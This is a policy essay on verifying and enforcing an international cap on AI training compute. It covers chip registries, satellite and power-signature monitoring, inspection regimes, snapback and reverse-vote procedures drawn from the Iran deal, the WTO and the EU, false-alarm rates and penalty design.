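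Companies sold millions of chips before anyone proposed tracking them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) study where enforcement fails as data centres get smaller. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. More work could probably trace much of the remainder, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

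Even a registry that covered 99 percent of those chips would still miss about 200,000. A state that held all the missed chips, and could run them together at the speeds assumed for the example agreement, could reach the cap in only two weeks.

Satellites can look for undeclared sites without the host country's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One computer program that searches images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample had only four of those. Electricity records have similar limits, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily day and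 night, as data centres do.

| Chips at one site | Satellite detection without deliberate concealment | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reliable | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Mostly reliable | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Poor | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Close to none | 79 years | 9½ months |

Satellite monitoring therefore works fairly well for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed it. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to monitor by satellite, since 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. Deliberate concealment weakens both conclusions. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study and that intelligence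 agencies may be able to see more.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a prohibited run more than a hundred times slower. A state that could otherwise use 100,000 chips would then be able to use no more than about 1,000 undetected. No combination of registries and satellites can reliably meet this standard today, though it is a demanding one. A hidden run that lasts nine months also gives intelligence agencies nine months to find it.

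Imagery is more useful as a warning of preparations before a sunset date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the sites it tracks took, or are expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. A party that planned to race after expiry would struggle to hide a new site of that size until the last month. But several smaller sites could add up to as much computing power, and Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that an image does not show whose models a building is running.

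### Checking what they compute

At a declared site, the technical body could track computing use in chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run at the cap of 10^26 FLOP uses about 69 million. If the operator can show that 80 percent of its hours went to permitted work, a hidden run using the rest would take almost five months to reach the cap, and longer if the operator can account for more.

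One way to check the accounts is to measure electricity use. Chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a method for detecting this rhythm, even as its speed drifts, with a meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method flagged at least 96 percent of five-minute observations of training and wrongly flagged 1 percent of those of permitted work.

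The study then tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training experiments, disguising the work also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to get an equally good model, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

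In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor on real hardware, but only one chip. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model trained on permitted work flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In the monitoring test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. The main weakness is that the operator could corrupt the recording of permitted work used to train the model. The monitor can then miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

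The sensor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, and a real system could wait for alarms on many chips at once. Still, the test does not show that the method would work at the scale of the example agreement.

Power sensors cannot show which model a company trained or how large the run was. Checking either would require the operator to log its work and let someone repeat parts of it. Suppose a log divides a run into 1,000 pieces, 5 percent of which are false. Repeating 60 pieces chosen at random would expose at least one false piece about 95 percent of the time. But for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the check would take 10,000 trusted chips 17 days. That is slow for a snapback complaint, though the results would give the parties a good record for a renewal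 conference.

The log must also be hard to rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that would record a timestamp and a short digital fingerprint for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator could keep the data secret but could not later substitute a different version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) considers devices that log random samples of traffic inside the data centre. Attaching these to individual chips would be very difficult. It is easier to place them between servers, but inspectors would see less.

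Repeating secret work also requires a computer that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead proposes that each side contribute computers it trusts and that the results be compared, which may be quicker to arrange. Cryptographic proofs that a particular training run took place could eventually reduce the need to repeat work, but they still need research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

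The parties could also slow forbidden training by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could easily carry text answers, but training across groups requires exchanging updates to the whole model. With a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one exchange over a link of one gigabyte a second would take 33 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take about 230 days. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and would notice if a company began to replace the slow links a few months before a sunset date. Improvements in distributed training could weaken the limit, and the limit might rule out some legitimate uses, such as generating video.

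Monitoring functions built into new chips would reveal more, but governments would have to wait years for enough of those chips to enter use. A rival would also struggle to confirm that the chips contained nothing else. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install separate devices, for instance in networking equipment, within months.

### Inspectors and insiders

Sensors can miss undeclared sites, so parties need a way to demand inspections of suspicious buildings. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse. Twelve hours would be quick enough for most AI runs, but under the MIRI draft the United States or China could block such an inspection.

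People who work on a secret project can reveal things that no inspector would think to look for. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed nuclear work that Iran had hidden from inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists protection for whistleblowers as one of four routes to verification. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to work well, whereas Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should rely mainly on them.

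Timing supports the more cautious view, because Iran had begun its secret work several years before the disclosure, while a training run may last a month. To stop a run, an engineer would have to recognise the breach, decide to take the risk and report it to the technical body within weeks. Insiders are therefore more likely to reveal a hidden data centre, which takes a long time to build, than to stop a particular run.

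### A month to reach the cap

The example agreement assumes that chips run at about 40 percent of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The final 30-day clock in the Iran procedure is about a day longer than that, and the complaint steps before it can take another 35 days.

If anything, the comparison overstates how well the procedure works, because the example agreement permits a run until it passes the cap, so there is no breach to complain about until day 29. If inspectors then need a week to confirm the breach, the complaint comes on day 36 and the chip controls return on day 101. By then, the violator could have performed 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

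The parties could get an earlier warning by requiring companies to declare every run above 10^25 FLOP in advance. A hidden run would then break the agreement on day 3. The table assumes that sensors raise the alarm at once and that inspectors again take a week.

| Arrangement | Complaint | Response takes effect | Computation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone, full Iran procedure | Day 36 | Day 101 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
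| Advance declaration, full Iran procedure | Day 10 | Day 75 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Advance declaration, five-day clock as in Bosnia | Day 10 | Day 15 | 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Advance declaration, chips paused during review | Day 10 | Day 10 | 0.35 × 10^26 FLOP |

Earlier warning achieves little if the old procedure follows it, because the violator still has time to train a model well over the cap. A shorter deadline for restoring controls helps much more, but those controls would only cut off new chips, and the violator could finish the run on the chips it already has. Only a pause in the use of those chips stops the run. Once they are idle, a slow and careful review no longer gives the violator extra computation.

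A pause also reduces the penalty needed to deter a violation. In the earlier model of deterrence, a violator with a gain of 10 went ahead because it expected to lose only 6.4. Suppose an interrupted run is worth only 1. With a 0.8 chance of detection, the expected gain falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. This is less than the expected loss of 6.4, so the same penalty is now enough.

The objection to a pause is that false alarms would hurt innocent companies. Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If the technical body ran such a test every day at 200 sites, it would get a false alarm about every five days. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million. The body could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor before ordering a pause, although deciding how much evidence is enough is difficult.

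Larger sites leave even less time. A one-gigawatt data centre could power about a million H100 chips, enough to reach the cap in under three days. No committee could confirm a breach that fast, so the parties would have to approve large runs in advance or use chips that stop working without a valid licence.

Late detection matters less for a sunset clause, unless the breach comes near the end of the term. If the technical body discovers in the second year that a company broke the cap in the first, the other party can still refuse to renew, although the model will already exist.

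### What inspectors learn along the way

Most of these methods would be more reliable if inspectors could see more, but a government may refuse to let them. Daley reports that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a crisis or a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they can't reach a deal, even if both want the limit.

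Some technologies make the conflict worse than others. A missile silo is easy to recognise from a distance and has no civilian purpose, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspectors have to go inside to tell which. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. A large data centre is somewhere in between, because it is visible from space but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

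Daley adds that better monitoring may not help. Suppose each inspection has a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden run, and a government wants at least an 80 percent chance over a year. It needs eight inspections. If each one exposes secrets worth 1 to the other side, and the agreement is worth 6 to that side, it will accept no more than six. If better analysis raises the chance per inspection to 30 percent, the government needs only five, and a deal becomes possible. But the same analysis may also extract more secrets from each visit. If each inspection then exposes secrets worth 1.5, the other side will accept no more than four, which is one too few.

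Even dull data, such as a long series of reports on chip use, might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment or how many of a country's chips are out of order. A government also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems could infer from records it hands over today.

Domestic politics can then widen the gap. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal, because verifying a ban on them would have required inspections. Opponents of a compute cap could likewise cite every conceivable way of cheating to demand more access, knowing that the other side would refuse.

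Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the technical body should be able to collect the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a run exceeded the cap, without collecting anything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the body collected. Digital fingerprints and repeated computations in a neutral data centre are meant to make this possible. Daley regards it as conjecture whether these methods could withstand a determined state, and they would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with other sources. An outside power meter seems easier to accept because it needs no access to code, though its readings would still show when a site was busy.

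### How earlier treaties arranged inspections

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database in Uppsala, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They worked with the data at a two-day event for about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students in April 2026. They sorted the mechanisms by whether the parties inspected one another, set up a new body or borrowed inspectors from an existing one.

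The parties did the inspecting themselves in 95 percent of cases in treaties between two states, while an institution did it in 47 percent of cases in treaties among many states. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national means of observation, and all seven bans on concealment, came from treaties between two states.

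Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty among many states needs its own inspectorate, with continuous remote monitoring as the main tool and site visits to follow up anomalies. The data support this only moderately. Many of the 99 mechanisms in the database come from the same treaties, so they are not independent cases. Institutions may also use more cameras because of what they inspect, such as stocks of nuclear material that stay in one place. The database describes what states agreed to and doesn't measure how quickly inspectors detected breaches.

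Their most useful proposal for snapback is an inspection that starts automatically when the monitoring data look wrong. They note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a powerful state protects the suspect. With an automatic inspection, no state would have to make an accusation or spend weeks or months deciding whether to make one. The example agreement could combine this with the two-party tradition by having the United States and China promise not to obstruct each other's satellites.

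By the same comparison, AI inspectors would also face two practical problems that nuclear and chemical inspectors have largely avoided. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

### A cap that limits less each year

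Everything so far assumes that 10^26 FLOP remains the right number to check. But at the rate Scher and colleagues cited, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continues, then a little over two years after signing, 10,000 chips could achieve in a month what once took 100,000. After three years, about 3,700 would be enough. Satellites could miss a project that small, and it would not break the agreement, because its run would stay far below the cap.

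Lowering the cap by the same factor would keep it tied to ability but make it harder to verify. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which a hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach in eleven days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as limits drop, while monitoring of known chips should remain more reliable. This is another reason to build a complete registry early, before small numbers of missing chips matter.

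The rate of improvement is uncertain, and an agreement could speed it up or slow it down. Companies that could no longer use more computation would have a stronger reason to use it more efficiently, unless the parties also restricted research into efficiency, as the MIRI draft would. The decay is a reason to give a sunset clause a short term, since the parties would have to revisit the number anyway.

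Computation used after training creates a different gap. Newer models can solve harder problems by working on them for longer, and Daley points out that this can add new abilities without another training run. In a year, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations answering questions, more than twelve times the cap, without breaching the agreement. A power sensor that distinguishes training from use would correctly show no violation, and there would be no grounds for snapback.

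To close this gap, the parties would have to limit how states and companies use their models as well as how they train them. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping each model inside a guarded data centre and monitoring everything it does there. But a government reluctant to reveal the size of its training runs would presumably be far more reluctant to reveal what its ministries and armed forces ask their models to do.

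## Who decides that a breach has occurred?

Penalties return only after someone with authority treats a sensor reading or an inspector's report as a breach. An agreement can give that authority to a single party, a technical body or a majority of members. It can also use a reverse vote, but a complaint or finding must still start the process, so the risk of abuse depends largely on who may make one.

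| Trigger | Speed | Risk of abuse | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party's complaint | Days | High, because the accuser needs no proof | Low, unless others refuse to accept the complaint |
| A technical body's finding | Days to weeks | Moderate, mainly through pressure on the body's leaders | Low while the body has leaders and money |
| A majority vote | Months or years | Moderate, because members may vote with their allies | High when members are divided |
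| A reverse vote | A fixed deadline, such as ten days for EU fines, 30 for the sanctions on Iran and 60 for WTO rulings | Depends on who can start it | Low in the vote itself |

A majority can take a long time to form. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board of 35 governments can refer a state to the Security Council, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in August 2002, but the board did not refer the case until February 2006, when 27 members voted in favour and three against.

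Requiring consensus is worse, since the accused country can block a decision or stay away. The commission that handled disputes under New START decided by consensus. When the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, the commission had not met since October 2021. Its predecessor under START I settled disputes while both governments wanted the treaty to work.

The MIRI draft combines consensus with action by a single party. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Executive Council can then find a violation and call for sanctions or require the violator to give up hardware. Scher and colleagues hope the process is quick enough that parties will wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. But the council has no deadline, and the United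 States or China could block any finding against itself. If the council delays or is blocked, the complainant could act alone.

The draft's technical body could not easily fill the gap, because its director-general serves a four-year term that can be renewed only once and only by consensus. Either power could therefore refuse a second term to a director-general whose findings it disliked.

### Trade rulings and empty seats

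The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used reverse votes since 1995. Its Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, normally decides by consensus, so one objection defeats a proposal. But the body adopts a dispute panel's ruling within 60 days unless all members agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals, according to WTO Center's *The legal text of WTO dispute settlement*. Rejection is unlikely because the winning party would have to agree to it.

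A similar rule covers the creation of panels. In November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. It can do this only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it.

The weak point was the appeals court, the Appellate Body. Each appeal must be heard by three of its seven members, and governments fill its seats by ordinary consensus. From 2017, the United States refused to approve new members as terms ran out. Only one member remained after December 2019 and none after December 2020, according to *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body* by Japan's trade ministry (METI). On 24 November 2026, Colombia made the 102nd proposal to start filling the seats, on behalf of 132 members, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional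 duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues the Appellate Body created obligations members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples.

A government that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, so the ruling never becomes binding. Most panel reports have been appealed this way, according to Lester in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, citing the WTO, puts the number at 32 by April 2025. Indonesia made such an appeal in a dispute with the European Union over raw materials. The United States did the same in February 2026 after a ruling against its tax credits, as reported by Kanth (2026) in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

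The WTO's dispute system still settles some cases. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. By then 61 members had joined an interim appeals arrangement, which had decided two cases, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States has not joined, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reported that the WTO's head was still urging Indonesia to do so that autumn. Governments that expect to lose disputes have little reason to join the arrangement.

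The reverse vote never failed, but the drafters left the appointment of judges to ordinary consensus, which let one government disable appeals. An AI agreement with an appeals panel could avoid this by making the original finding final if no judges are available within, say, ten days. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final, but they have not agreed to it.

### Fines that ministers could not easily stop

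The European Union limits government deficits to 3 percent of GDP. In 2003 finance ministers declined to step up enforcement against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the limit. Reforms in 2011 therefore introduced a reverse vote for euro-area countries. A fine proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it.

The main test came in 2016, when ministers found on 12 July that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend fines, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016). The fines could have reached 0.2 percent of GDP. Both governments asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission proposed to cancel the fines. Ministers let that proposal stand on 8 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive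 deficit procedure*. Spain also got two more years to bring its deficit under the limit, and Portugal got one.

Transparency International EU's *Fudging the eurozone budget rules* pointed out beforehand that changing the Commission's proposal would require a qualified majority. The voting rule was meant to protect fines, but in this case it made the decision to waive one harder to overturn. This may not have mattered much, since Slovakia's finance minister, Peter Kazimír, said that governments did not want to reverse the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*. The Commission may have anticipated what they wanted. No country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit at the time, according to auf dem Brinke (2016) in *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*.

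The Commission also has discretion before the question of a fine arises. The European Court of Auditors' *Preventive arm of Stability and Growth pact* criticised the Commission for making extensive use of its powers to reduce the budget adjustments it required. In June 2024 the Commission judged Spain's excessive deficit to be "temporary", a spokesperson told Euronews (2024).

The EU did fine Spain nearly $21 million in 2015, but for false statistics. Auditors in Valencia had failed to report health spending for several years, according to Courthouse News' *EU Fines Spain $21M for Flawed Deficit Report*. Spain challenged the fine in court and lost. Officials could compare the reported figures with the real ones, whereas "effective action" on a deficit is a matter of judgement. One fine can't establish a pattern, but it suggests governments find a narrow factual breach easier to punish.

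Automatic rules seem to have moved discretion to an earlier step in these cases. In trade it moved to appointments, and in the EU to the Commission's proposal. In the Iran case, the E3 could decide when to give notice, and they waited more than five years after their formal complaint.

In the example agreement, officials of the technical body would probably gain this discretion. They could call a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP a breach, or call the evidence unclear and delay. The parties could limit this discretion by defining breaches as facts that inspectors can measure, such as an undeclared run. They could also give the body ten days to rule and put the complaint to a reverse vote if the body missed the deadline. Officials would still keep some discretion, because they would decide what to measure and how carefully.

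### How many alarms are real?

Even an honest technical body will sometimes accuse innocent parties. Suppose that 5 percent of parties breach the agreement in a given year, and that monitoring catches 90 percent of breaches but also wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant parties. Out of 1,000 yearly reviews, 50 involve a violator, and monitoring flags 45 of them. The other 950 involve compliant parties, and monitoring flags about 48 of those, so only about 49 percent of the flags are correct.

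Now suppose the body acts only if a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags a breach. The second test confirms about 41 of the 45 real flags but only two or three of the false ones, so about 94 percent of confirmed flags are real. But the two tests together catch only 81 percent of breaches.

Requiring a second test weakens deterrence only slightly. Under the earlier condition, a violator compared its gain with the expected penalty, d × a × C. A compliant party also faces an expected penalty if the false-alarm rate, f, is above zero, so the deterrent is the difference between the two expected penalties, (d − f) × a × C. If the penalty is 20 and the chance of applying it is 0.9, the difference is 15.3 with one test and 14.5 with two. Either is enough to deter a government that would gain 10 from a breach, and the second test removes 95 percent of the false accusations.

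The benefit depends on the second test being independent, and real tests rarely are. A scientific simulation may resemble AI training in both its power use and its network traffic. An operator that falsifies its log can mislead every check that relies on it. Intelligence agencies can also depend on the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one defector, known as Curveball, who had made up his account.

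If the second test also wrongly flags half of the first test's false alarms, the share of confirmed flags that are real breaches falls from 94 to 63 percent. The table gives results for other breach rates.

| Parties that breach in a year | Real flags, one test | Two independent tests | Two tests that share half their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% | 63% |
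| 20% | 82% | 99% | 89% |

If an agreement deters most breaches and relies on a single test to detect them, most of its alarms will be false. These errors could gradually discredit the technical body, even though the agreement is working.

A 5 percent false-alarm rate for a whole country is also hard to achieve. A country with 100 large data centres, each tested daily, would undergo 36,500 tests a year. Keeping the chance of any false alarm that year at 5 percent would require each test to be wrong only about once in 700,000 times, assuming errors are independent. The day-long power test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated was wrong about once in 1,000 times.

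Daley proposes that both sides measure these rates before they negotiate, by testing against agreed methods of cheating, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Daley cites a group of seismologists and other experts who spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI negotiators could not wait that long, and even with measured rates, governments would still have to decide how many false accusations they could accept.

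### Punishing for a limited time

Economists have studied how to sustain an agreement when honest parties sometimes appear to cheat. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members promise to limit production but cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces or when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below a set level, every member abandons its limit for a fixed number of periods and then returns to it.

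In the model no firm ever cheats, so every price war follows weak demand. The firms know this but still start price wars, because if they stopped responding to low prices, any of them could cheat without being punished. Limiting the length of each price war preserves the cartel, since a permanent one would end it after the first period of weak demand.

The payoffs from the discussion of expiry dates (3 a year for mutual restraint, 1 for a race and 5 for cheating alone, with each year worth 0.9 of the one before) can show what this means for a compute cap. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90 percent of years in which someone cheats and in 5 percent of years in which nobody does. After an alarm, both sides race for T years and then restore the cap. The value v of the agreement to a state, over and above what it would get from a permanent race, is

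v = 2 + 0.9v(1 − 0.05x), so v = 2 / (0.1 + 0.045x), where x = 1 − 0.9^T

A state that cheats gains 2 at once but raises the chance of a suspension from 5 to 90 percent. It does at least as well by complying if 0.9 × 0.85 × x × v is at least 2, where 0.9 is the yearly discount factor, 0.85 is the increase in the chance of a suspension, x is the share of the agreement's value lost in a suspension, and v is that value. A one-year suspension is too short to meet this condition, but a two-year suspension is long enough. With two-year suspensions, the agreement is worth about 18.4, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms and 13.8 if the first alarm ended it permanently.

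A lasting lead in AI would change this. If the payoff from cheating alone were 13, as in the harsher version of the earlier model, the suspension would have to last 25 years.

The cartel's method also fits AI badly because models trained while a cap is suspended continue to exist after it is restored, whereas a price war ends when the firms restore their limits. The example agreement should therefore keep the cap in force after an alarm and suspend access to chips instead. If foreign chips are worth 1 a year to China, losing them for three years is a loss of about 2.4 in present value. With the same alarm rates, cheating raises the chance of that loss by 85 percentage points, which is an expected loss of about 2.1. This is just enough to deter a gain of 2, but even a permanent loss of chips would not deter a gain of 10.

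The three-year penalty should end automatically unless the technical body finds a new breach. The UN sanctions on Iran returned with no end date, so an accused government that complies afterwards still needs its accusers' consent to have them lifted. A fixed term limits the harm from a false alarm. It also lets a real violator wait out the penalty and keep its model, so inspectors would have to seal or destroy any prohibited model before chip supplies resumed.

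### Letting small breaches pass

George Downs and David Rocke, who were among the scholars with doubts about easy promises and high compliance, also defend mild penalties. In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), they ask why governments gave the old trade system such weak enforcement. A government signing a trade agreement does not know which industries will later demand protection, or how strongly. It may therefore prefer a penalty high enough to make it comply in most years but low enough to let it break a rule when domestic pressure is exceptional.

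Suppose a government normally gains 1 from a small breach, but gains 6 in one year out of ten. Leaving the agreement would also let it do as it liked, but it would lose 5 by leaving. If it expects to lose 2.9 for a breach, it complies in the nine ordinary years, and in the tenth it breaches, accepts the penalty and stays in. If it expects to lose 14.4, it won't breach while it is a member, but in the tenth year it does better to leave than to comply.

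One worry about the example agreement is that companies would treat a small penalty as a fee for exceeding the cap. If a company declares a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and loses new chip licences for a year, it has broken the cap, but inspectors know about the model and the agreement survives. The parties could accept that outcome for declared runs only slightly above the cap, but not for a concealed run or one large enough to produce the abilities they were trying to prevent.

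Tolerance also helps with measurement error. Suppose inspectors' estimates of a run's size follow a normal distribution around the true size, with a standard deviation of 10^25 FLOP. A company that trains exactly at the cap would appear to exceed it half the time. If penalties apply only when the estimate is above 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the chance of wrongly penalizing that company falls to about 2 percent, while inspectors would still catch about 98 percent of runs at 1.4 × 10^26.

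But they would catch only about 16 percent of runs at 1.1 × 10^26, so companies would soon learn to train a little over the cap. Negotiators should therefore set the written cap below the level that worries them.

### When the accuser is also accused

The government that reports a breach may have broken the agreement itself. In 2020, almost the whole Security Council rejected the American attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran, because the United States had left the deal two years earlier. Russia later contested the snapback notice from France, Germany and the United Kingdom by alleging that they had breached the deal themselves. The WTO has a similar problem, since the United States can bring complaints against others while blocking rulings against itself by appealing them to an Appellate Body that has no members.

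If an accused government could not file complaints until it had cleared itself, a violator could protect itself by accusing its rival first. If China were hiding a training run, for example, it could file a complaint about an American data centre, and the United States would have to answer that complaint before it could report the run. Both governments would learn to accuse early, on whatever evidence they had.

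Barring only governments with a proven breach from complaining is fairer, but it can still protect a violator. Suppose the technical body confirms that an American company exceeded the cap, and a week later American intelligence finds a much larger secret training run in China. If the United States has lost its right to complain, the larger breach may go unanswered. That would harm every other party as well, because the American breach does not reduce the danger from a model trained in China.

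The parties could instead hear both complaints separately and apply both penalties if the evidence supports them. The technical body should also be able to open a case itself, so that the response to a valid warning does not depend on the record of the government that sends it. Accusations about unrelated matters should not count as a defence. For example, when Russia suspended New START in 2023, Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine, which the treaty did not cover.

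The accuser's veto also needs a limit, because under the Iran procedure a permanent member could be both accuser and judge. In the example agreement, a complaint alone could lead to an inspection, but the accuser could use its veto only after the technical body had confirmed a breach with two kinds of evidence. This would give both China and the United States some protection against an invented charge.

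Punishing governments whose accusations fail would discourage honest complaints. With the error rates used earlier, about half of the complaints based on a single test would be wrong even if every accuser acted in good faith. Making the accuser pay for an inspection that finds nothing would discourage frivolous complaints with much less effect on honest ones.

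## Would the returned penalties still hurt?

Even if the technical body confirms a breach and nobody blocks the response, the violator may already have most of what it wanted from the agreement by the time the penalties return. The example agreement suspends only chip export controls, but negotiators could also offer other benefits they could later withdraw, such as cloud access, market access and joint safety research.

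| Benefit | Who can withdraw it | When the violator feels the loss | Cost to the state that withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips and memory | The United States, Taiwan and South Korea | Over months and years | Lost sales, though other buyers may replace them |
| Chip-making machines | Mainly the Netherlands and the United States | Over years | Lost sales |
| Rented computing abroad | The data centre's owner, its host country and the United States | Within days | Lost customers, often in friendly countries |
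| Market access | Each importing country | Within weeks | Higher prices for its own buyers |
| Joint safety research | The governments and laboratories taking part | At once, but only for new results | More danger from the violator's AI |

### Chips, machines and rented computing

Chip controls hurt China because it makes few AI chips of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, which on paper will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Huawei has been using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

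China could still break the cap without imports. At the speeds assumed for the example agreement, 880,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. Huawei's chips would take longer, because their software is less mature and half are a version meant for one stage of answering users' requests. But even if they took ten times as long, the run would finish in about a month. Chip controls would instead hurt by limiting how many customers Chinese companies could serve and how large their later projects could be.

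The United States would lose little by restoring the controls at present. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that production is so oversubscribed in 2026 that H200 chips made for China would almost certainly displace chips for American customers. If so, Nvidia could easily find other buyers for those chips. This makes the threat to restore the controls more believable. But it also means the United States would lose little by making a false accusation, which gives China another reason to insist on independent evidence before the controls return.

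Suspending the controls in the first place would be a much larger concession. The Institute for Progress earlier estimated that a complete export ban with no smuggling would give the United States 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Approving sales of a single advanced Nvidia chip, the B30A, would greatly shrink that advantage.

Washington would also need other suppliers to follow its lead. In mid-November 2026, it and nine partners signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA. The signatories include South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. A day after announcing the declaration, Washington released new licence requirements for chips going to several countries, including two of the signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according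 to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Governments that face American controls themselves may be less eager to help restore them against China.

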